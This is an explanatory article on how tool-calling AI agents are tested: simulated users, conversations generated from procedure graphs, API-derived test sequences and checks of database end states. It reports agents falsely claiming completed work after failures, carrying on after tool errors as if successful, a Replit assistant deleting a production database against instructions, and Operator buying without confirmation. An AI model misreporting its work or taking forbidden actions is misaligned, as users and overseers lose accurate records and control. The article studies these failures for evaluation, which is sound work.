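# Testing AI agents that call APIs: generating conversations that trigger tool calls and checking their effects

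## Why is an agent's reply not enough to tell whether it did the job?

An AI agent is a large language model that has instructions and a set of tools, converses with a user, and acts on other software through application programming interfaces (APIs). An API is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs, such as a request to look up an order or refund a payment. Testing an agent requires holding a conversation with it and then finding out what the conversation changed. The agent's own account is the easiest evidence to get, but it is often false when something has gone wrong.

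Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an August 2026 account of a system for testing agents, opens with a traveller asking a support agent for a quiet hotel room, away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and replies that it has added the request. But the booking's special requests field is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in. Anyone reading only the conversation would call it a success.

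Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this failure "false success" and measured how often it happened in 9,876 published runs of eight model families on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent failed in 1,730 of those runs. Advani used text patterns to separate final messages that claimed completion from those that admitted failure, and a hand check of 200 cases agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time. The agent claimed the work was done in 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 48% in the retail tasks and only 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the result independently, which may explain the lower rate, but Advani had only one such domain.

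These are shares of failed runs, not of all runs. Across the three domains, Advani counted 616 false successes, about 6% of all runs, and a tester who believed the closing messages would have passed them all. The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Both models are now old, but the problem persists. *RUIBench* (2026), a November study of agents that operate robots, reports that 82.1% of failed attempts by Claude Code and 70.9% of those by Codex ended in a claim of completion. In most of these cases, the agent had not looked at the scene again before making the claim. The study covered only 30 tasks, and operating robots is very different from booking hotels, so the numbers do not carry over directly.

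*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which studied agents' running reports on their own progress, concludes that these reports help diagnose a run but are unsafe to rely on alone when the tester can establish the facts from trusted records.

### How a language model acts on other software

The gap between reply and record comes from the way tools work. A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer writes a description of each tool: a name, an explanation in ordinary words, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments that the tool accepts. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out what happens next:

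1. The application sends the model the user's message together with the tool descriptions.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments.
3. The application reads the request and runs the operation, for instance a database query.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, which either makes another call or writes a reply to the user.

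For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers do the third step. In every case, the model receives the tool's description and result, but not the code that produces the result.

To handle the quiet room request, the agent might call `get_booking` to find the reservation, `modify_booking` to add the preference, and `update_ticket` to close the support ticket. Only the `modify_booking` call adds the preference to the booking, but the model can write "I've added your request" whether or not that call ran.

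Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems such as calendars and company databases. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that without a common standard, every new data source needed its own custom connection. Under the MCP specification, a program that offers tools (a server) responds to one kind of request by listing its tools and their schemas, and to another by running a tool. If the tool cannot carry out the call, the result includes an error flag and, ideally, an explanation that lets the model correct itself. However, in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the research paper on ThinkingBox, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that after a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, agents sometimes carried on as if the action had worked.

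### What a call can touch

Some APIs are internal, meaning they belong to the company that runs the agent, like the API for its order database. Others are external, like those of a payment processor or calendar service that another company operates. What counts as external depends on the setting. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) note in a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog that "external" may mean anything outside the corporate network or anything beyond the local machine. The difference matters to testers because a company can usually copy, reset and inspect its own database, but it can see an external service only through what that service's API returns.

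Calls also differ in whether they change anything. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which update records or send messages. A read call leaves the service's state unchanged, while a write call changes that state, meaning everything the service has stored at a given moment. Programmers call any change of state that a call causes a "side effect", even an intended one. The new entry in the booking's special requests is a side effect that the traveller wants, whereas a changed room rate on the same booking would be an unwanted one. Li and colleagues report that agents in ThinkingBox's travel tasks have 28 tools that read and 10 that write.

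A tool's labels can help a tester decide which calls to check, but they cannot establish what a call did. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four optional labels, which state whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed domain. If a server omits a label, the standard's default is the worst case. MCP's maintainers insist that the labels are only hints, since a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway.

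An agent does real damage through write calls. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two incidents. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They criticize ordinary testing because an average success rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file.

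### What makes up a test

A test case for such an agent has four parts. The quiet-room test, as Microsoft describes it, fills them in like this:

| Part | In the quiet-room test |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The booking has no special requests, and the support ticket is open |
| User with a goal | A simulated traveller asks for a quiet room, and gives the booking reference and the exact preference only when the agent asks |
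| Available tools | Functions that look up bookings and customer profiles, and functions that change bookings and tickets |
| Way to decide pass or fail | The booking must contain the preference, the ticket must be solved with the right resolution, and the reply must say that the preference is subject to availability |

A simulated user is a script or a second language model that plays the customer. Li and colleagues write the same structure as x = (b₀, g, T, U, C), where b₀ is the starting state, g the user's goal, T the tools, U the rules the simulated user follows, and C a set of checks hidden from the agent. The agent also works under a policy, the written rules on what it may do, such as when a customer qualifies for a refund. The policy for ThinkingBox's travel tasks is 3,684 words long, so even an agent that picks the right tools can make many mistakes in applying it.

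In software testing, the oracle is whatever decides whether a test passes or fails, and it is the hard part. A tester can write down the starting state, the user and the list of tools in advance, but the oracle has to return the right result for runs nobody has seen yet, including ones that reach the goal or fail in ways the tester did not foresee.

Besides the reply, a tester can read the trace, which records the whole run, including the messages and, where the tester can see them, the tool calls and their results. A trace shows if an agent never called `modify_booking`, but the presence of the call is weaker evidence that the agent did the job. Li and colleagues point out that an agent may call the right API for the wrong customer, or change a record before getting a confirmation that the policy requires. A tester who demands one fixed sequence of calls will also fail agents that did nothing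 wrong. In the quiet-room case, an agent might open the support ticket first, skip the customer's profile because it does not need it, or repeat a lookup after a temporary fault.

Having another language model judge the trace (an LLM judge) may not solve this. Advani asked five judge models to tell false successes from real ones in the tau2-bench runs. Measured by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, no judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when given the full task specification. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. They were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current ones, so the exact ceiling is probably out of date.

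The test therefore has to check the records themselves. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that may end with "Your flight has been booked", when the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Salesforce makes the same case for refunds in describing its own benchmark, CRMAgentBench. Someone checking whether a refund went through would look in the billing system rather than reread the chat, and would also look for changes that should not be there.

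Checking records is the best of these options for most tasks, but whoever specifies the correct end state can be mistaken. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in tau2-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test allowed for. Some duties also aren't recorded in any database. The quiet-room agent has to tell the traveller that the hotel cannot promise the room, and only the reply can show whether it did. Microsoft uses a judge model to check only that, and code to compare records for everything else.

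### From single calls to whole conversations

Early tests had no database to inspect. *Gorilla* (2023) scored a model on a single API call by comparing the call's structure with that of a reference answer, and *API-Bank* (2023) supplied 314 test dialogues in which people had reviewed the expected calls and responses. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) gives a typical API-Bank item in which a user asks for (5 + 6) × 3 and the model should call a calculator with that formula. Matching the call is a fair test of a calculation, which stores nothing, but a poor test of a booking, which has to change stored data. Arcadinho, Aparício and Almeida objected in *Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents* (2024) that existing datasets only mapped single utterances to calls. The models they tested, now long superseded, handled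 individual steps well but often went wrong somewhere in a complete conversation. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard began with single calls and moved to tasks with several turns and steps in version 3, according to the survey *A Desideratum for Conversational Agents* (2025). The tau-bench family added a simulated customer for the agent to talk to and a live database for it to work on. ThinkingBox uses the same design for 507 business tasks.

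A test that begins with a conversation and ends with a database check can go wrong at either stage. The tester first has to get the agent to make the call. If the simulated traveller never gives the booking reference, or gives up after two messages, the agent has no opportunity to use `modify_booking`, and the run doesn't show whether it would have used it correctly. The tester then has to find out what the call did. Microsoft could check the booking directly because it had built the hotel's database for the test. A tester with only a chat window can't see the booking record, and one whose agent charges a card through another company's payment service may see only the response that service returns.

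## How are test conversations generated from written procedures and rules?

A customer-service procedure already lists many of the situations an agent will face and what it should do in each, which makes it a good source of tests. The simplest approach is to give the procedure to a language model and ask for sample conversations. But the model may invent steps that aren't in the procedure, or keep writing the same easy conversation and miss branches such as the one where the customer gives a wrong order number. In 2024, Arcadinho and colleagues at Zendesk, a customer-service software company, tried to prevent both problems by having the model first turn the procedure into a graph. Several later generators work in a similar way.

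### From a procedure to a graph

Zendesk's pipeline uses GPT-4 for all the writing. It begins with an intent, which is a reason for contacting support, such as "order not received". The model writes a procedure from the intent. The prompt forbids vague steps like "explain the company's policy" and requires the procedure to resolve every conditional it includes. The paper's running example is one sentence long and lets a customer whose order did not arrive cancel it or get a refund if they give a correct order ID. The procedures in the dataset are much longer, averaging 315 words and 11 steps. The model then lists the APIs an agent would need to carry out the procedure, with their arguments and outputs. A company can use its own procedures and APIs instead.

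Next, the model generates a flowgraph of the procedure from the agent's side. Each node is a message the agent sends or an API call it makes, and each edge is a customer's reply or an API's output. In the example, the agent asks for the order ID and then looks up the order with a function call. If the function finds the order, the agent asks whether the customer wants to cancel or get a refund. Otherwise, the agent asks for another ID and repeats the lookup.

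A flowgraph represents the customer only on its edges. To bring it closer to a dialogue, the model rewrites it as a conversation graph, in which customer messages, agent messages and API calls each have their own nodes. Ordinary code then checks both graphs against a few structural rules, such as requiring a flowgraph to have only one starting node, and discards any graph that breaks them.

### Leaving the happy path

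A graph built this way contains only happy paths, meaning conversations in which the user cooperates and nothing goes wrong. To add harder cases, Zendesk's pipeline attaches a new customer message to each agent node with a probability of about 20%. The message is either off topic or an attack, such as an attempt to manipulate the agent. In every case, the correct response is for the agent to say that it is only there to help with the original issue. This tests whether the agent stays on task, but it doesn't cover the many other kinds of difficulty that real customers cause.

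In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe JourneyBench, a set of 703 test conversations built from procedure graphs. For each happy path, in which the user gives every required detail and every tool works, they made one variant in which the user withholds a required detail and another in which a tool fails. In both variants, the agent should stop before making any call that depends on the missing detail or the failed tool. They scored agents on the arguments of their tool calls, and gave zero to any conversation with a missing, extra or misplaced call.

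They tried two designs. One gave the model the whole procedure at once, and the other used a control program to show it only the current step. With GPT-4o, now an old model, the scores were:

| Conversation | Whole procedure at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Happy path | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| A required detail is missing | 0.309 | 0.530 |

A tester who used only happy paths would have concluded that the two designs were equally good.

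Difficult users are harder to write into a graph in advance. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, simulated four kinds of behaviour:

- The user asks for something the tools cannot do, such as a window seat when the booking API has no seat option.
- The user chats about unrelated things, and complains if the agent ignores it.
- The user loses patience.
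- The user sends fragments, such as "Book train, 2".

All four lowered agents' success rates. A separate model tracked which details the user had given and made sure the user eventually gave the rest, so missing information could not explain a failed run. An impatient simulated user becomes more likely to get angry each time the agent reports a failure. This kind of test needs a live simulated user because a conversation written beforehand cannot react to the agent.

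### Choosing which paths to test

Each route through the conversation graph, from the opening message to an end, is one possible conversation. The number of routes may be unlimited because the graph can contain loops. In the order example, a customer could give a wrong ID any number of times. Zendesk's pipeline therefore samples routes, favouring nodes that earlier routes have rarely visited.

Every node starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 each time a route passes through it. At a fork, the chance of choosing node n is inversely proportional to its weight:

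P(n) = (1/wₙ) / (sum of 1/w over all the nodes at the fork)

Suppose the fork leads to "cancel" and "refund", and one earlier route went to "cancel". The weights are 2 and 1, so their inverses are 1/2 and 1. Dividing each inverse by their total, 3/2, gives "cancel" a chance of 1/3 and "refund" a chance of 2/3. If the second route also goes to "cancel", its weight rises to 3, and its chance on the third route falls to 1/4. The chance that the first three routes all take the same branch is therefore 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. If the sampler chose evenly every time, that chance would be 1/4.

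The method makes it likely, but does not guarantee, that the tests will visit every node. It also counts nodes individually, so the tests may include a wrong order ID in one conversation and a refund in another, but never a refund after a wrong ID. JourneyBench avoids the problem by using only graphs without loops, which have a finite number of routes, and listing every route. These graphs cannot represent a customer who goes back and tries again.

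*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) describes a generator for debt-collection calls that also favours transitions that earlier conversations have covered less. As it writes each conversation, it sends the tool calls to a real backend. If the production system would reject a tool call, generation fails, which keeps the faulty conversation out of the data. The conversations are meant for training agents, but an impossible tool call in a test's expected answer would be just as harmful.

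### From routes to tests

For each sampled route, GPT-4 writes a full conversation, including the API calls and their results. The pipeline then cuts the conversation after every customer message and every API result, and each cut produces one test. The agent under test receives everything up to the cut, and the expected answer is whatever the agent in the written conversation did next. For example, if the customer has just given an order ID, the expected answer is the lookup call with that ID.

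Arcadinho and colleagues used the pipeline to build a dataset called ALMITA. GPT-4 produced 84 intents and 168 procedures, two for each intent. Automatic checks and two human reviewers then removed material at nearly every stage. The reviewers kept 192 of the 217 conversations, which gave 1,420 tests. The dataset is narrower than its size suggests, because all 192 conversations come from just 18 procedures covering 14 intents.

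To test whether the graphs helped, the Zendesk team also had the model write 50 conversations directly from the procedures. The reviewers judged 34 of these (68%) valid, compared with 88% for the full pipeline. But the full pipeline had an advantage because people had already removed some bad flowgraphs. Adjusting for that lowers its figure to about 78%, and with only 50 conversations in the comparison, a ten-point gap could be chance. A stronger argument for graphs is that a program can list their branches and check which ones the tests have covered. The team did not measure how varied the resulting tests were.

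Invented procedures may also differ from what customers really ask for. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) took its procedures from about 350,000 real transcripts at Dialpad, a business communications company. A language model extracted the steps that human agents had taken, and a clustering algorithm grouped them into 858 workflows. Filtering and expert review reduced these to 80 written procedures. The team then generated 1,800 scenarios from the procedures and kept 500 for which GPT-5.5 had successfully produced a conversation, which may have removed the hardest ones. Even so, the best model they tested, GPT-5.4, passed only 34% to 59% of the scenarios, depending on which language model acted as judge.

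A more basic limit of Zendesk's way of splitting conversations into tests is that the agent's mistakes can't accumulate the way they would with a real customer. Each test starts from a fixed history in which everything has gone correctly. If the agent looks up the wrong order in one test, the next test still starts from a history in which it looked up the right one.

Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, trained four small models on customer-service conversations and tested them on 84 others. When every turn followed a correct history, training raised the average share of successful turns from 28.5% to 47.7%. When the models instead continued from their own earlier turns, the best completed 8 of the 77 conversations that required tools, the next best 3, and the other two none. A judge model that also considered policy and the user's goal passed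 none. The test on whole conversations was harsh, since it accepted only the exact tool calls in the reference and used fixed user messages. The models were also far weaker than current ones. But the comparison shows that single-turn scores can rise a great deal while almost every whole conversation still fails.

ALMITA's 2024 results are now out of date. The best model, GPT-4o, passed 88.9% of the single tests but got every test right in only 14.1% of the conversations. The worst, a small Llama model, did so in 1.6%. Even the conversation figures come from separate tests, each with a corrected history, so they don't show how a live conversation would have gone. On the other hand, the tests compared each reply with one expected answer, and Arcadinho and colleagues acknowledge that this may have failed some acceptable replies. They also ran the pipeline without human review, which produced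 2,696 tests and ranked the models in the same order. Automatic tests may therefore be good enough to compare models, even if many individual tests are wrong.

### Combining rules

A procedure lists steps in order, but much of an agent's policy consists of separate rules that may apply together. A generator can vary which rules come into play. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this by setting each condition as met or unmet. To book a driving test, for instance, the user must be old enough, be eligible for the test and ask for a valid time slot. These three conditions give eight combinations, and the agent should make the booking only when all three are met. For each case, a language model writes a matching request and starting database. AgentOrca, now called SOPBench, also has the rules written as program code, which is used to determine what the agent should have done. People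 had to write the rules and tools by hand for each of its five domains.

*IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) automates more of the work, starting from the agent's instructions and the structure of its database. A language model extracts the individual policies and gives each a difficulty score. It also rates every pair of policies from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to come up in the same conversation. These ratings become the edge weights in a graph whose nodes are the policies.

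To create a test, which Levi and Kadar call an event, the system does the following:

1. It picks a target difficulty at random from a set range.
2. It picks a first policy, with an equal chance for each.
3. It moves from policy to policy, choosing each next one with a probability proportional to its rating.
4. It stops when the difficulties of the chosen policies add up to the target.

The ratings are meant to keep the combinations plausible. When Levi and Kadar ignored them and moved at random, they got unrelated policies, and when they always chose the highest rating, they got near-duplicates on the same topic. The ratings are a language model's estimates, and Levi and Kadar suggest that real conversations could supply better ones.

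The system must also create a database in which the request makes sense. If a user asks about an order that does not exist, the agent can only report that it found nothing, and the conversation does not test the policies. IntellAgent first writes the story with symbols, such as user U1 and order O1, then adds database rows for each symbol and puts the real values into the story. In one published example, a customer called Emma asks to change her default address. Partway through, she asks about her spouse's recent order, claiming that she has permission, and then returns to the address change. The agent should verify her identity and change the address, but refuse to discuss the order. The database contains both spouses and the order, so the agent could break this rule. However, the finished story still has the symbol A2 in place of Emma's new address, so the simulated user would have to make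 one up.

Levi and Kadar generated 1,000 events for each of two domains from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They compared the success rates of six models, all now superseded, with the same models' results on tau-bench. The correlation was 0.98 for the airline domain and 0.92 for retail. This is encouraging for automatically generated tests, but some agreement was likely because IntellAgent reused tau-bench's instructions, tools and database structure. IntellAgent also showed that all the models had trouble with rules about getting the user's consent, a weakness tau-bench did not check for.

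### One request, different right answers

Many rules depend on facts that the user doesn't mention, so an agent may have to grant one customer's request and refuse the same request from another. The airline policy in tau2-bench, for example, allows a customer to cancel a booking if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, they are travelling in business class, or they have insurance that covers their reason for cancelling.

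| What the database holds | Right response to "Please cancel my booking" |
|---|---|
| Economy, no insurance, booked weeks ago, flight on schedule | Refuse and explain why |
| The same, but in business class | Cancel |
| The same as the first, but the airline has cancelled the flight | Cancel |

A test of such a rule therefore needs both a request and a matching database. The software company SAP built a generator around this point, which Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *EDGEGEN*, published in September. It works in five stages:

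1. **Tools.** The generator links tools whose outputs can serve as inputs to others, and a language model picks a sequence of them that the policy allows.
2. **Rules.** A language model extracts rules from the policy and keeps the five most important. Each rule is either in or out of a given test, so there are at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including the empty one, which is the happy path. A language model then removes combinations that contradict themselves.
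3. **Database rows.** A second agent, which writes read-only database queries, looks for existing records that fit both the tools and the rules. If it finds none, the generator starts again with another choice.
4. **Task.** A language model writes the user's request and a list of statements about what the agent should do.
5. **Verification.** The generator checks that the names and facts in the task match the database, and that the tools and records make the right response possible. If either check fails, it discards the task.

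Each test includes the rules that the user's request challenges, and the agent should still obey them. In one case, a user called Monica Reed wants to cancel and rebook her flight, saying that it has already left or has been badly disrupted. The database lists the flight as available, so the agent has to look up the status rather than take her word for it. Users in these tests may make false claims, but only ones that the agent can disprove by checking the database.

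Without this grounding, generators often produce tasks that nobody could carry out. Abichandani and colleagues adapted an older generator, TaskBench, to the same airline. One of its tasks asked for a flight from San Francisco to Boston, although the airline serves neither city, and gave a user ID in a format that the database does not use. Because of its extra checks, EDGEGEN uses about 22,600 tokens for each airline task, compared with about 2,200 for TaskBench.

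### Are the generated tests correct?

A task can match the database and still be wrong if the generator has misread the policy. Abichandani and colleagues compared the rules that the model extracted with lists they made by hand. For the airline, 90% of the extracted rules were right, and they covered 87.5% of the handmade list. One incorrect rule barred passengers from exceeding their free baggage allowance, although the policy lets them pay $50 for each extra bag. A test built on that rule would fail an agent for correctly selling an extra bag. The model extracted 40 airline rules, so a generator that keeps only five never combines the rest.

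Some tests also fail to check the rules they are meant to test. One published airline task is meant to test two rules, one about telling the customer the booking reference and one about listing baggage fees. But its statements check only whether the agent chose the right airports and searched for the right connection, so an agent could ignore both rules and still pass.

In the same study, a review of 20 runs that had received full marks found that only 6 of 10 airline runs and 4 of 10 runs on ToolSandbox, a set of device-management tasks, were truly correct. The rest had loose or wrong statements, missing details in the task, or mistakes by the judge model. The sample is small, but testers should not assume that a run that passes such a test is correct. Failures were somewhat more reliable, with the agent at fault in 19 of the 27 failed runs examined.

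*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more rigorous method to find bad tests. It generates tests from written manuals, favoring the passages that earlier tests have covered least. For each test, a language model writes checks on the agent's tool calls. In an example about office equipment, the monitor an employee wants is in stock, so the agent must not create a purchase order. Separately, the model writes a formal description of the manual's rules, stating when each tool may run and what it changes. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, then looks for a sequence of up to 16 tool calls that the checks accept but the rules forbid. It also looks for sequences that the rules allow but a single check rejects. Any such sequence means that either the checks or the formal description is wrong, and a language model tries to repair the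 error.

MANTRA generated 703 test cases in six domains, of which 285 passed its check. Many of the others might have been usable after human review, which the authors did not carry out. The check could also miss errors, since the same language model wrote both versions and could misread the manual in the same way twice. The authors inspected all the cases that passed and found no example of this. Still, the check rejected more than half of the tests, which suggests that a generator may let many faulty tests through if it relies on a language model to check its own work.

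EDGEGEN's main evidence concerns training. Abichandani and colleagues generated 15 tasks for each of three benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 attempt each task eight times. They fine-tuned six smaller models on the successful runs, then tested them on human-written tasks. They measured progress, which is how much of a task the agent gets right on a scale from 0 to 1. Average progress rose for all six models on all three benchmarks. On the airline tasks, Qwen2.5-3b had the largest relative gain, rising 42% from 0.26 to 0.37, but a larger Qwen model that started at 0.81 gained only 0.01.

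The EDGEGEN study's test sets had only 10 to 15 tasks each, so a single task could move a score noticeably. Harder or more numerous training tasks did not always help. Qwen2.5-3b did best after training on tasks that challenged one rule, and worse with two or three. In a separate experiment with 10, 30 and 60 training tasks, both models tested did best with 30. Improvement after training also doesn't show that the tasks are good at finding faults. Testing that would require running them on an agent with known faults and counting how many they expose, which the study did not do.

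## How are tests generated from the API itself?

Many APIs have no written customer-service procedure, but most have a formal description and often a set of ordinary software tests. A generator can use these to choose the calls that should happen, then write a request that ought to cause them. The tester therefore has the expected answer before the request is written, and a program can run the calls to confirm that they work. It is still difficult to write a request that sounds like it came from a real user and has a clear right answer.

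### From one call to one sentence

Much business software offers a REST API, a common kind of web interface in which each endpoint (an address combined with an operation) does one job, such as creating a support ticket. Developers usually describe the endpoints in a standard format called OpenAPI, and programs that generate test calls from these descriptions existed well before AI agents. At IBM Research, Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*, adapted the approach to agents:

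1. A program turns each endpoint into a tool that an agent can call.
2. A language model writes test calls for the tool. Some use only the mandatory arguments, some use all of them, and some use a selection.
3. Another model rewrites each call as a sentence that a user might type.
4. The framework runs the original call directly and records the API's response.
5. An agent gets the sentence, the tool and ten similar tools from the same application. The framework then compares what the agent did with the recorded call and response.

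The first version of the study used 747 test cases for 88 APIs from three business applications, and a September 2025 revision expanded this to 2,400 test executions over six. Bandlamudi and colleagues sort the errors into four classes. In the first version, they ran 629 of the cases on two models, both now far behind current ones, with these results:

| Class of error | Share of test cases (Mistral-Large, Llama 3.1 405B) |
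|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Wrong tool (3%, 1%); calling a tool over and over (2%, 3%) |
| Filling in the arguments | Wrong type (20%, 45%); wrong value (18%, 44%); missing argument (9%, 19%); invented argument (1%, 8%) |
| Reading the output | Output the agent could not interpret (4%, 2%); output too long for the model (1%, 0%) |
| Running the tool | Access refused (1%, 1%); server fault (1%, 1%) |
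| No error | 53%, 35% |

The agents nearly always found the right tool, even among ten similar ones, but often got its arguments wrong. In one case, the call should have contained the number 100 and the sorting instructions "Priority" and "DESC". The agent sent 100 as text, "priority" in lower case, and "DESC order". The framework also counts changing "john doe" to "John Doe" as an error, so some of these mistakes might not have mattered to a user.

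The tool's description may also be at fault. When the IBM team added one example of a valid input to each description in a ticketing application, the share of error-free cases rose from 11% to 76%. But the team had generated the examples in the same way as the test calls, so the examples may have resembled the tests more than they would resemble real requests.

### Choosing a sequence of calls

Most real tasks need several calls, and a random sequence of calls is usually impossible to carry out. For example, an agent can't refund an order until it has the order's ID. Many generators, including EDGEGEN, therefore start with a tool dependency graph. *ToolVerse* (2026) defines this as a graph in which each node is a tool, and an edge runs from tool A to tool B if B needs A's output or can only run after A. A path through the graph is a candidate sequence of calls.

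The simplest way to sample a path is a random walk, which repeatedly moves to a tool that can follow the current one. *ASTRA* (2026) limits the length of each walk and discards a sequence if neither the task nor the earlier calls can supply a required argument. *EnvFactory* (2026) applies a similar rule during sampling. It also lets sequences branch, because a plain walk can't represent a task in which one call needs the results of two separate lookups.

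The quality of the sequences depends on the quality of the graph. For *In-N-Out* (2025), experts annotated which outputs could feed which inputs across 550 APIs, and language models without special training did poorly at finding these connections. For *ParaAgent* (2026), three language models voted on each possible link in a graph of 50,011 tools, and a fourth broke ties. Only 29% of the 147,503 links are strict requirements. The rest describe an order that can vary with the task, so a test should not enforce them.

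Running the calls is a stronger check than voting on them. *ToolSpace* (2026) builds its graph from records of real tool use and keeps only the tasks that work when a program replays them. The graph also links calls that change the same object, even if neither passes a value to the other. *Firefly* (2026) goes further by having a model explore the graph through real calls to live servers before it writes the task. Most of these systems produce training data for agents, but a test generator has to solve the same problem.

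### StateGen: tracking what each call changes

A dependency graph shows which calls can follow one another in general, but not whether a call is possible at a given moment. For example, a cancellation can follow a lookup, but not if an earlier call has already cancelled the order. *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with StateGen, which uses a state machine instead. (A 2026 system called STATEGEN is unrelated.) The state machine models the service by tracking what currently exists and how each call changes it. Huang and colleagues had to write the rules for each API by hand.

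StateGen builds a sequence one call at a time. At each step it lists the calls that the current state allows, picks one and updates the state. Its choice depends on pairs made up of a call that produced or changed a value and a later call that uses it. Any pair that has not yet appeared gets priority. If there are none, the chance of choosing a call is inversely proportional to how often its pair has appeared. Zendesk's sampler, by contrast, counts only single nodes.

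The generator can also split the sequence at a random point. It copies the state, continues the sequence separately in each copy, and joins the two continuations with an if-else condition. The result is a short program. StateGen runs the program and records the resulting values and stored data as the expected answer. It then runs the program again with the condition reversed, so that the test covers both branches.

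Two GPT-4.1 agents then turn the program into a task description. One writes the description, and the other checks whether it is natural, avoids needless detail, and is precise enough for someone to reproduce the program. The second agent can approve the description, ask for changes, or declare the program impossible to describe naturally. They have at most three rounds.

Huang and colleagues used StateGen to build a benchmark called StateEval. They generated 60 programs for each of three settings:

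- a web service that stores user sessions in a database
- PyTorch, a library for the numerical arrays used in machine learning
- the speech tools of the company ElevenLabs, which include text-to-speech and phone calls

Three of the researchers read all 180 programs and their descriptions and rejected 27, or 15%, for reasons such as ambiguous wording. They then randomly picked 40 from each setting, making 120 test cases. Every path through a program has five API calls.

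Asking GPT-4.1 to write the programs directly worked less well. Its programs had fewer distinct pairs of neighbouring calls, and many needed repairs before they would run.

GPT-4.1, the best of the five models tested, solved 56% of the cases on its first attempt, and Qwen2.5-Coder, the worst, solved 25%. All five are now old, so the kinds of error are more useful than the scores. GPT-4.1 solved 78% of the PyTorch cases but less than half that share of the session-service cases, perhaps because its training data contained far more PyTorch code. In the ElevenLabs setting, a tester who checked only for error messages would have missed between 52% and 83% of each model's failures, because the programs ran without errors but did the wrong thing, such as placing a phone call in the wrong voice.

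StateEval's tests are coding tasks, not dialogues. The model gets a complete description, averaging 717 tokens across the benchmark, and writes one program. It can't ask a customer questions or look at the result of one call before deciding on the next. StateEval therefore tests whether a model can plan a sequence of calls, but not whether an agent can work out from a conversation which calls to make.

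*Agent Seer* (2026) generates dialogues from the tool descriptions that a Model Context Protocol server provides. But it uses invented tool outputs instead of running the tools. Language models both write the scenarios and judge their quality, so a scenario might score well because it looks plausible to a model. The study covered only seven sets of tools.

### STAGE-Claw: writing the task and its end state together

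A task that spans several applications may have no single program to serve as the answer. In *STAGE-Claw*, published in June, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) generate the end state instead. Their system makes tests for personal assistants that use a computer's files, browser, calendar, email, reminders and notes. Each test is a set of five things:

B = (q, E₀, G, R, V)

Here q is the user's request, E₀ the starting state of the applications, G the required final state, R a scoring guide, and V a program that checks the result. The agent under test sees only q and E₀.

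An authoring agent, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, turns a person's short hint into a full task. For the hint "AI Conference Tracker", the assistant has to combine conference schedules, emails and the user's preferences into a plan, then create the matching calendar events, reminders and notes. The authoring agent also adds difficulties like conflicting sources and out-of-date entries.

A separate checking agent rebuilds each task's starting state twice to see if it comes out the same, and checks whether a program can score the result objectively. It sends weak tasks back for repair, on average 2.67 times per task. Human reviewers then rejected 6 of the 46 candidates, leaving 40. Each accepted task cost about $35 to $40 and took one to two hours to build.

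Liang and colleagues tested 11 models with reasoning turned off. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 77.1 out of 100, and MiniMax-M2.7 had the lowest, 47.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second on tasks it had written. That may have given it an advantage, although GPT-5.5 was only a fraction of a point behind.

A run passed if it scored above 60. The failed runs usually had several faults each:

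| Fault | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing, incomplete or misdirected change to an application | 95.4% |
| Wrong format, such as a missing field | 75.0% |
| Caught by a planted difficulty, such as conflicting sources | 69.7% |
| Inadequate checking of facts or links | 59.2% |
| Required information left out | 52.6% |
| Task left unfinished | 49.3% |
| Unwanted extra output | 44.1% |

In one failed run, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a good report on a company's competitors and handled most of the planted difficulties. But it saved the follow-up meetings in a calendar file and the notes in a text file instead of creating them in the calendar and notes applications.

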